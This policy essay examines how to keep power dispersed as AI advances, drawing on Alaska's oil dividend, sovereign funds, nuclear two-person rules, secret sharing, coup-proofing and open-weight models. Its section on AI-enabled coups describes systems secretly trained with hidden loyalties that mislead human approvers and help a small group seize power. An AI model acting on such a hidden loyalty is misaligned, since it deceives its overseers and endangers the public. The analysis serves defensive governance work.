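Jay Hammond, the governor, doubted that this was enough. Politicians could still spend the earnings on projects for their friends, and voters could repeal the amendment. He explained in his essay *Diapering the Devil* that he wanted to set everyone's self-interest against that of the few who would otherwise get the money. If each resident received a yearly dividend from the earnings, anyone who raided the fund would be taking money from every household.

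His first scheme paid people more for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state. The US Supreme Court rejected it in 1982 because it discriminated against newcomers, so the state paid everyone the same, starting with $1,000 that year. A formula later gave residents about half of the fund's average earnings over five years.

The plan seemed to work in 1999. Oil was cheap and the state was short of money, so its leaders asked voters whether the government could use some of the fund's earnings after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. Opponents warned that dividends would shrink, and about 83 per cent of voters said no. The vote was only advisory, but politicians left the earnings alone for years afterwards.

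### The dividend shrinks

Oil prices collapsed again in 2014, and by 2016 Alaska, which had no state income tax or sales tax, had a deficit of billions of dollars. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 a person. Legislators failed to override the veto, which would have taken the votes of three-quarters of all members.

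A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law already required the state to pay the full amount. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. The state constitution forbids earmarking revenue in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made no exception for dividends. The Legislature therefore had to appropriate the money each year, and the governor could veto the appropriation, even though residents had treated the dividend as theirs for 35 years.

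| Year | Payment per person | Part paid as energy relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | None |
| 2016 | $1,022 | None |
| 2022 | $3,284 | About $650 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | None |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

The old formula remained in law and would have paid roughly $3,800 in 2025. Prices have more than tripled since the first dividend, $1,000 in 1982. Sabbatini (2026) reports in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* that the 2025 payment was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. The 2026 payment was $200 higher because oil prices rose during the Iran war.

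Dividend recipients did fight back. Mike Dunleavy won Alaska's 2018 election for governor after promising full dividends and repayment of the earlier cuts. To help pay for this, he vetoed more than $400 million of spending on services in 2019. Students, doctors and others who relied on those services protested, and opponents began a campaign to recall him. He restored some of the money, and the Legislature kept paying less than the full dividend.

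By 2025, state services and the dividend were competing for the same fund earnings. Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the fund covers 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of state operations. That year's dividend cost $685.3 million, which was less than 1 per cent of the fund's value but more than the budget of any department except education and health. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years, which suggests that they still worry a little about losing recipients' votes, though high oil prices help explain the large payment in 2022.

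### The principal survived

The Alaska Permanent Fund's principal is intact. The fund has earned $114.5 billion since 1977, paid out $51.4 billion of that for dividends and services, and kept the other $63.1 billion invested, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

Hammond's theory can explain part of this, because any plan to spend the principal would threaten every future dividend. But the principal also had a written protection that the dividend lacked. Spending it would require a constitutional amendment, proposed by two-thirds of each house and approved by a majority of voters. Politicians could shrink the dividend just by passing a smaller budget, and voters could protect it only through their votes for politicians.

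No amendment to spend the principal has reached the voters, so nobody knows whether they would have protected it without dividends. Voters may also have had less reason to defend the dividend than American pensioners did to defend Social Security. Fortune (2025) describes a mother who could pay a $2,600 bill with her dividend and her two sons'. But a $1,000 dividend is 2 per cent of a $50,000 income, and many people who earn that much would rather lose it than pay an income tax.

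### Norway, Iran and Nauru

Norway has kept a much larger fund without paying anyone a dividend. It made its first deposit in 1996, and by the end of 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion. That is more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, while Alaska's fund is worth about $120,000 per resident. The Norwegian parliament spends the fund's money through the national budget, and since 2001 the main parties have agreed to spend roughly its expected real return, which they now put at 3 per cent a year.

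That guideline is a political agreement, not a constitutional rule, and parliament exceeded it during the Covid-19 pandemic. Norway also had stable parties, high taxes and a capable civil service before it had a fund, so its success doesn't mean that any country could do the same. Still, Norway shows that a fund can survive without paying personal dividends. Norwegians benefit through hospitals, schools and pensions, and they could vote out a parliament that cut these services.

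Iran let its cash payments to the public lose most of their value even though they were popular. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the price of fuel, electricity and bread, and began paying each person 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45, to compensate. In 2014 it asked better-off families to give up the money, but more than 70 million people signed up again. The government kept the payment at 455,000 rials, and by 2022 it bought only about a tenth as much because prices had risen.

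If prices rise by a share *i* each year, a fixed payment keeps only

1 / (1 + *i*)ⁿ

of its value after *n* years. At 25 per cent inflation, that is about 11 per cent after ten years. A government that cut a payment by nine-tenths overnight would give recipients an obvious moment to protest together. Inflation spreads the same loss over more than a hundred monthly payments, none of which looks much worse than the last. Indexing the payment to prices would help, although the government would still publish the index.

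Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, lost its fund altogether. After independence in 1968 it invested phosphate royalties in a trust that was worth more than A$1 billion by the early 1990s. The trustees invested badly, including in a London musical, and the government borrowed heavily against the assets. In 2004 receivers acting for creditors took over the trust's best-known property, a Melbourne office tower. Nauruans could vote, and many landowners had a motive to protect the trust because it owed them money personally. But the trust disclosed little about its accounts, whereas Alaskans learn every autumn exactly how much they will receive. Nauru's government also went on providing jobs and free services while the money ran out.

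### From gifts to switches

All of these governments kept control of the assets. Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI income by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces it. The proposals range from voluntary gifts to machines that people can turn off themselves.

| Scheme | Who can cut people off? | What could people do about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from wealthy owners | The donors | Appeal to other donors |
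| Universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state | The government | Vote, sue or protest |
| Sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of assets | The government, or whoever manages the fund | Vote, sue or protest |
| Universal basic capital, income-earning assets of one's own | Controlling shareholders, or a government that changes the law | Vote the shares, sell them or sue |
| Capital with a switch | Anyone who disables the switch or replaces the machine | Turn the machine off |

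A state that pays a basic income has to tax companies to fund it, and some of those companies may move abroad. A sovereign wealth fund that owns shares in a company receives dividends wherever the company moves, and can vote on how managers run it. With universal basic capital, the dividends go straight to citizens, so a government would have to change the law or interfere with the company to stop them. Leaving them out of a budget wouldn't be enough.

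But personal ownership doesn't always give people more control. Trammell and Ho note that a democratic state fund that used its votes forcefully might influence companies more than millions of scattered shareholders could. Control also depends on how many votes each share carries. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, each with ten votes, and citizens own the other 90, each with one vote. The founder has 100 votes to the citizens' 90, and so can outvote them even though they own 90% of the shares.

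A state fund poses the opposite danger because the government votes the shares. If the fund owned half of every large AI company, a president who controlled it could choose many of the companies' directors. That power would be as useful for gaining control of their systems for himself as for regulating the companies.

Trammell and Ho consider three reasons for the state to invest on people's behalf instead of giving them cash that they could use to buy shares. First, many people might save too little because they were used to living on wages and trusting the state. Second, concentrated ownership might endanger everyone else, especially if the wealthiest owners could build armed drones. A person deciding how to spend a cheque has little reason to take that danger into account. Third, the state might invest more cheaply than millions of small owners, or be able to invest in private companies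 that would not deal with them.

The switch is the only one of these schemes that gives people something to withhold without a court's help. Like a strike, it would work only if many people acted together, since one idle machine in a hundred million would hardly matter. Owners would also lose their income while the machines stood idle. The other schemes rely much more on powers that recipients must already have, such as a vote that politicians respect or a court order that police enforce. Sceptics point to this dependence on enforcement, although transfers to elderly people show that support can outlast a person's ability to work.

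### Citizens' shares in 2026

The largest current experiment with personal capital is Trump Accounts, an American savings scheme for children that opened on 4 July 2026. The government contributes $1,000 for each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents request it. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, the money must go into funds that track an index of mainly American shares, and the child generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18.

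The Treasury set up about 70 million accounts, but International Business Times' *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account* reported that it was unclear in November how many were active. On 1 December, the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) put total deposits, including donations and government money, at over $9 billion, or about $130 an account. Even $1,000 growing at 7 per cent a year would be worth about $3,400 after 18 years, and an owner who then withdrew 4 per cent annually would receive about $135 a year.

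These accounts are harder to cancel than a budget item because the money in them belongs to the children, who could sue if the government took it. But they give their owners almost no influence over companies, since an index fund's manager normally votes its shares. SpaceX promised one share to each active account in December, and Elon Musk promised to match it after mid-June 2027. Families also lack the usual shareholder's option of leaving, because they can't refuse donated shares or sell them for five years.

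From 2005 Britain opened similar accounts, called Child Trust Funds, for children born since September 2002, usually with £250 from the government. A new government ended the scheme for babies born after 2 January 2011. Children who already had accounts kept their money, but nobody organised effectively on behalf of those not yet born. Hundreds of thousands of young adults later failed to claim their accounts. Congress could let the $1,000 contribution lapse just as easily for children born after 2028.

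Other proposals would give the public a direct stake in AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue hand over half their equity to a government fund. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that the fund would hold an estimated $7 trillion and pay out 5 per cent a year, or a little over $1,000 per American. The government would receive voting shares and equal representation on the companies' boards, according to PYMNTS' *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. The bill has almost no chance of passing. In the Trump administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put any AI shares into children's accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund.

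In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) called for a National AI Dividend Fund. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* suggests financing such a fund with returns on public investment, charges for scarce resources such as grid connections, and royalties on valuable public data. The fund would pay into savings accounts for young people. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has ordered a study of an AI wealth fund but hasn't said who would finance it or who would qualify. In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, Cannon (2026) proposes giving American adults accounts that hold technology shares.

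Anthropic's plan is closer to the voluntary end of the range. In October it committed 5 per cent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve, with another 2 per cent at the board's discretion each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations or pay particular groups directly. Anthropic will wholly own the fund and had yet to explain how it would be governed. Recipients would own no shares, so they would have no vote if Anthropic stopped paying. Ordinary shareholders might not have much more say. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders would largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

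AI companies may have reasons to want the public as a partner. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Policy feedback makes the point about regulation more serious, because people who live on dividends from AI companies would have a motive to defend the dividends, which could mean defending the companies. These voters would lose a little money whenever a regulator fined one of the companies or refused to let it switch on a dangerous but profitable system.

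## Requiring several people to authorise powerful AI systems

Both the people who run a dangerous AI system and voters who live on dividends from AI companies may want it switched on. Threshold authorisation makes it harder to switch on, because an action goes ahead only if at least *k* of *n* designated people approve it. The simplest case is the two-person rule, which the US military applies to nuclear weapons.

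### What the two-person rule guards against

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) follows a launch order from the president to the missiles. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers. When an order arrives, each crew checks its codes against sealed codes from a safe, then uses other codes in the order to unlock the missiles. At the set time, both officers in a crew turn their keys together, which counts as one vote. Two of the five votes are enough to launch the missiles. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people.

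A rogue officer would therefore need the cooperation of a partner and a second crew, as well as codes that come only with a launch order. Knight-Boyle thinks a launch without the president's order is extremely unlikely.

The same system makes it hard for crews to stop an order that does come from the president. Suppose each officer independently has a 0.1 chance of refusing. A crew then votes to launch with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and at least two of the five crews do so 99.4 per cent of the time. If each officer had a 0.5 chance of refusing, the missiles would still launch in more than a third of cases. The crews also have little basis for refusing, since they sit underground and don't know why the president gave the order.

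The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, under a policy that dates from 1948. The Congressional Research Service notes that military leaders must transmit and carry out the order. The president doesn't need Congress's approval, even to strike first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with this.

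Officers must refuse an illegal order, but Knight-Boyle explains that only a few senior ones would know enough to recognise one. A former head of the nuclear forces told her it was "implausible" that these officers would simply obey a president who ordered a strike for no reason. A former Pentagon planner was more worried about a president who behaved erratically during a war, when a strike would be easier to justify legally.

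Officials have twice tried informally to add a second approver for US nuclear launches. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to check with him or Henry Kissinger if Richard Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley gave similar instructions near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Officers did not have to follow either instruction.

A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would require the defense secretary to certify that any order to strike first was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle objects that officials might argue over whether an enemy attack had already begun, and that the bill would in practice give an unelected official a veto over an elected president. The bill would also be a weak check on a determined president, who nominates the defense secretary and can dismiss him.

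Earlier presidents had worried more about being unable to launch. Dwight Eisenhower allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons without him after a major attack, if they couldn't reach him in time. Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Later presidents gradually withdrew these powers because they thought the risk of a mistaken launch outweighed the benefit. But submarine crews could still physically launch without outside codes until the Defense Department finished installing coded locks in 1997, so the safeguard on submarines was partly a written rule until then.

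### Rival armed forces

A two-person rule stops either person from acting alone. Rulers who fear a coup often divide command differently, by creating a second armed force that can fight the first. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) studies how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, and half succeeded. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who led the last of them, was still in power when Quinlivan wrote.

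According to Quinlivan, the second force must be strong enough to fight disloyal troops near the capital but needn't be able to win a civil war, and it should report directly to the ruler rather than through the defence ministry. Saudi Arabia stationed its National Guard between the capital and the regular army. Rulers recruited these forces from people with special reasons to be loyal, such as relatives or members of their own tribe, and Asad put his brother in command of one.

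A ruler can run out of loyal recruits. During the war with Iran, Iraq expanded its Republican Guard from one brigade to 28, far more than Saddam Hussein could fill from his home town and inner circle. After the Gulf War he created a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the Republican Guard.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested the strategy with data from many countries and 16 case studies. She found that rival forces made coups less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. They did much less to stop forces from coordinating with one another. Rival forces did not make coup attempts rarer, however, and creating a new one raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Rulers may create such forces when they already expect trouble, which could explain part of that increase. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses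 Hot Topic*, De Bruin also suggested a more direct cause, saying that a new rival can make the army resentful and angry.

De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) extended the research to 110 countries over fifty years. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that she found an armed rival makes such an escalation more likely.

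Other researchers also doubt that rival forces make a ruler secure. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated precautions ended runs of repeated coups and gave rulers time, but that the general risk of a coup stayed high. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, adds that a ruler who fears a coup may hesitate to send his best guard units against rebels, which makes rebellion more likely.

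These forces protected rulers from their own officers but gave the public no control over the rulers. Two automated armies that both obeyed the president would not give the public any control either. De Bruin's explanation depends on soldiers having their own reasons to resist, which obedient machines would lack. Rival AI forces could restrain a president only if someone with different interests commanded one of them, and a dispute between the commanders could then become a war.

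### How cryptography can enforce a threshold

A lock that needs several keys avoids this danger because it doesn't give any keyholder an army. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to make such a lock. His method uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret that opens a lock is the number 7. The person who sets up the lock chooses a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

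*y* = 7 + 3*x* (modulo 11).

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. When *x* is 1, *y* is 10. When *x* is 2, the sum is 13, which leaves a remainder of 2, so *y* is 2. One keyholder receives the point (1, 10) and another receives (2, 2).

Together they can work out the slope. Between the two points, *x* rises by 1 and *y* changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from the first point, to *x* = 0, gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

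Neither keyholder alone learns anything about the secret. A line through (1, 10) could start from any whole number from 0 to 10, with a slope of 5 if the secret is 5, or 10 if the secret is 0. Because every slope was equally likely, all eleven secrets remain equally likely, and a faster computer wouldn't help. Real systems use enormous numbers so that nobody can guess the secret by trying every possibility.

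A third keyholder could receive (3, 5), and any two of the three could then recover the secret. To require three people instead of two, the designer adds an *x*² term to the formula, because three points are needed to determine the resulting curve.

In the basic scheme, the person who hands out the points knows the secret, and anyone who sees the keyholders combine their points learns it too. Newer methods let keyholders create a key jointly and use it without assembling it in one place. A company could use such a key to encrypt a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how the model behaves. This would control who could open a stored copy. To control what people did with the model afterwards, the hardware would have to require fresh approval for particular tasks or periods.

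ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, already uses a similar arrangement to guard a master key that helps computers check that they have reached the right address. It normally uses the key four times a year, in ceremonies that it broadcasts online. At least three of seven outside volunteers must help open the equipment. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed one ceremony by several days. Then the Covid-19 pandemic stopped volunteers from travelling, so some sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff and took part remotely. The volunteers agreed to this and anyone could watch, but the staff temporarily held keys that were meant to prevent staff from acting alone.

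### How many approvals to require

Suppose five people decide whether to activate a powerful military AI system. Each independently has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, which here means willing to approve an abuse. If the system needs three approvals, the chance that enough of them are corrupt is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009.

The three terms cover the cases where exactly three, exactly four and all five people are corrupt. The first begins with 10 because there are ten ways to choose three people from five.

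Now suppose the activation is legitimate, but each approver independently has a 0.1 chance of being wrongly unavailable. Three absences block it, so the calculation is the same. Other thresholds favour one kind of safety over the other:

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that corrupt approvers can authorise an abuse | Chance that absences block a legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
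| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If an abuse would do 100 times as much harm as a blocked activation, requiring four approvals is best. For a system that defends hospitals from a cyberattack, a blocked activation might do ten times as much harm as an abuse, in which case requiring two approvals is slightly better than requiring three. A single threshold therefore won't suit every system. Requiring unanimity would almost never allow an abuse, but, like the liberum veto, it would often block legitimate decisions.

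All of these figures depend on the approvers being independent. Suppose instead that one person appoints all five, with a 10 per cent chance that he plans an abuse and chooses people who will support it. The chance of capture is then at least 10 per cent, whether the rule requires one approval or five.

A weaker connection between the approvers can also make the rule much less reliable. If there is a 5 per cent chance that something such as pressure from a shared employer corrupts all five at once, and they are otherwise independent, a three-of-five rule fails 5.8 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity only reduces this to 5 per cent, and it still blocks at least 41 per cent of legitimate uses. Having a rival institution choose two of the approvers would probably help more than raising the threshold.

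### Proposals for dividing control of AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could secretly train a system to serve a particular person or group, even after others started using it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

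Proposed rules against using AI for coups would bind the heads of AI companies and governments as well as ordinary users. Developers would train their systems to refuse to help with coups, monitor how their own staff used them, and let auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties. The same proposal would also give several independent groups access to the most capable systems, so that no single group could use them without others being able to respond. Governments could buy military AI from several developers and divide control of it so that nobody commanded enough to seize power.

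The proposals combine shared approval with rival forces. Shared approval could stop an executive from secretly removing a model's safeguards, and giving other groups access would help them resist if the approvals failed. But wider access also creates more opportunities for theft and misuse. De Bruin's findings also suggest that dividing military AI among rival commanders could make a coup attempt more violent.

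Hidden loyalties would also threaten a threshold rule. Five approvers might consult the same AI system about whether a request was lawful. If someone had secretly trained it to mislead them, all five could approve an abuse in good faith. Their judgements would be more independent if they consulted AI systems from different developers, though those systems might share some training data and flaws.

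### What AI companies say they do

AI companies say they already require several approvals for some actions, mainly to prevent theft. In its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic recommended this for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy advanced models. It said that its own employees had no permanent access to the most critical systems and had to ask a colleague for temporary access, giving a business reason.

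When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that access to the model's weights required two people's authorisation. It also limited how quickly data could leave the network where it kept the weights, which would give its security staff more time to notice a theft. But the security standard it applied did not cover sophisticated insiders, who might have the best chance of misusing a model.

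OpenAI said in 2024 that employees needed approval from several people to access storage containing model weights, and that this access expired after a set time. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from the same year, described a high security level at which employees generally could not access raw weights on their own.

These controls work much like the two keys held by a missile crew. They make it harder for one employee to steal a model, but they may not restrain a chief executive who has the authority to instruct both of the employees who must give approval.

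Decisions about releasing models involve more senior people. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate. The officer, Jared Kaplan, was senior enough to disagree with the chief executive, but both were co-founders and part-owners of the company, so their judgements were unlikely to be fully independent.

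OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. When the company restructured in October 2025, this power became part of an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, did not join the company's board, but almost all the foundation's other directors sat on both boards.

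Companies have published much less about who must approve a large training run, or who can deploy a powerful model internally before its release. A committee that reviews only public releases would do little to stop executives from using an unreleased model to gain power. The proposals in *AI-Enabled Coups* are therefore more demanding than most controls companies have described.

### Who controls the approvers

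The people who want to use a system should not choose everyone who must approve its use. A legislature, a court and the company's employees could each select some of the approvers, who would serve fixed terms. Medieval Genoa used a large committee to choose its chief magistrate, the podestà, for a similar reason. Someone would still have to replace approvers who died or lost their keys, and whoever did so could gradually gain control of the group.

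Who can change the rule matters just as much. If a chief executive can cut the number of required approvals from four to one, he ultimately needs only his own. Changing the threshold should therefore require at least as many approvals as using the system. Anthropic can rewrite its release policy itself, whereas OpenAI would have to renegotiate or break an agreement with two states to remove its committee's power. OpenAI's rule therefore has outside protection, as long as the attorneys general are willing to enforce it.

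Outsiders also need to be able to check that the approvals are real. A company can publish its procedure without showing that it follows the procedure for every copy of a model. The METR researchers who work inside Anthropic could ask to see access records and interview the people who give approvals. Some chips can also issue a signed statement about the software they are running, which an inspector can check remotely. The inspector would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and know that the company had declared all its chips.

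A military system is harder to check because the government has good reasons to keep its details secret. Opposition legislators could inspect it on the public's behalf, with their own engineers and the right to see how each approval was given. But the executive would have to let them into the building, and an executive that no longer depended on voters or soldiers might refuse.

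## Do open AI models keep power dispersed?

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. An executive can keep inspectors away from its own AI systems, but it can't easily stop citizens from running a capable model that a developer has already published. Supporters see open-weight models as a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's later compliance, because a developer can't recall the copies once thousands of people have them.

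In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but about a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

### What an outsider can do with each layer

A developer can publish some parts of an AI system and keep others private.

| Layer | What it contains | What an outsider can do with it |
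|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained parameters | Run the model, adapt it, and keep it after the developer withdraws it |
| Code | Programs that train or run the model | Check the programs for flaws and reuse them |
| Data | The text and other material the model learned from | Look for errors or planted examples and, with enough chips, train a similar model |
| Protocols | Shared formats for exchanging messages and files | Connect to a different provider without rebuilding everything |

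Access to a model's weights does the most to make users independent of its provider. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can run an open-weight model privately and adapt it to their own tasks, and that no provider can change or withdraw it.

An open model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably check them for hidden loyalties. Access to the training data would help, but most leading open-weight developers don't publish it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo models, which have been much smaller than the leading models.

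Open weights also make it easier for customers to leave a provider that abuses its position, since several companies can host the same model and compete on price. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at their developers' advertised prices. Leaving has also become more realistic. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but that newer open models can do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

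Users who switch to a rival provider still can't take months of conversations and corrections with them, as the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) points out in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. And the threat of leaving restrains a company only if it needs customers, so it doesn't restrain one that keeps its best model for itself.

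### How far open models trail

Researchers measure the lag by how long ago the best closed model was about as good as today's best open one. Edwards and Emberson (2026) did this for each day from January to late May 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, using an index that the research institute Epoch AI builds from many tests. They counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

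The gap between open and closed models may be larger than public tests show, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is a newer comparison that uses a different index. Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the closed frontier of 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grew by a day each day that no better open model appeared. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

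In cybersecurity, AISI put open models' lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

All of these estimates compare models that companies have released. A group trying to seize power with an unreleased model might be further ahead, and outsiders have no good way to measure by how much.

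The same lag would also matter more if AI progress sped up. Suppose the length of task that the best AI can complete doubles every *d* months, and open models trail by *L* months. The best closed models can then complete tasks

2^(*L*/*d*)

times as long as the best open ones can. These are invented rates of progress:

| Time for task length to double | Advantage with a 3-month lag | Advantage with a 6-month lag |
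|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

Open developers would use AI to speed up their own research too, so the lag might shrink. But they would do that research with weaker models and usually fewer chips.

How well an open model holds its value as the frontier advances depends on what people use it for. If it can check a contract or a city's accounts today, it will do so equally well next year. But a model that defends a computer network has to withstand the best attackers, so its owner becomes less safe as attackers get better models. Open weights therefore do more to keep people independent of a provider than to help them match a powerful opponent.

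### Who decides on the next release

A developer that publishes one model is free to keep the next one closed. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was committed to open source AI. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open. According to Edwards and Emberson's data, Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is available only through the company's own service. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max closed.

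Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It later published the weights, but whether to do so was the company's own decision.

Developers that are behind have a commercial reason to publish their models' weights, because free weights attract users who would otherwise pay the leader. A developer that took the lead would have more to lose by giving its model away. If this is the main reason companies publish weights, the public can expect a steady supply of good open models but rarely the best one.

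### The chips needed to run a model

Open weights are useful only to people with hardware that can run them. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Stanger writes that new laptops with an Nvidia chip can run a model with 120 billion, about a ninth as many. She describes such a model as approaching frontier capability, which seems generous when a much larger model trails the frontier by six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more cautious finding from August 2025, that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier's performance within a year. Stanger also warns that an AI agent on someone's own laptop may still run under permissions that its vendor wrote and can change.

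Groups with equal access to a model can still have unequal power, because one may have more chips to run it on. A government with a million chips can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model as opponents with ten thousand. As with the shares and funds discussed earlier, who benefits from hardware depends on who owns it.

Chip shortages can also delay the next open model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai has postponed releases as a result. American companies have also made it harder to train new models on their models' outputs. The article estimates that the lag could grow to nine months. Raschka's December figures show no such gap yet, but current restrictions on training would mostly affect later models.

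### One owner for the main library

Most people download open models from a few websites, mainly Hugging Face. In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open.

Nvidia has a good reason to keep that promise, because people who run open models need chips. But its interests sometimes differ from those of the site's users. DeepSeek is moving its models to chips made by Huawei, and Nvidia would gain if the site made such models harder to find. Nvidia could do this gradually, through search rankings or download limits, so users might never agree that it had broken the promise. A government could also order a single owner to remove many models at once.

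If a model's licence allows copying, users could respond by putting copies on another site, with or without a promise from Nvidia. They would still have to rebuild the links, tools and audience that make the original site useful. Nvidia can also change its mind unless it puts its promise in a contract that outsiders can enforce.

### The danger of releasing weights for good

Unlike a veto, which designers can set to expire, a published model stays available even if it turns out to be dangerous. AISI explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model gives up these options permanently. People with the weights can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

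British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could cheaply turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

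The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available. A shorter lag spreads power more evenly but leaves defenders less time.

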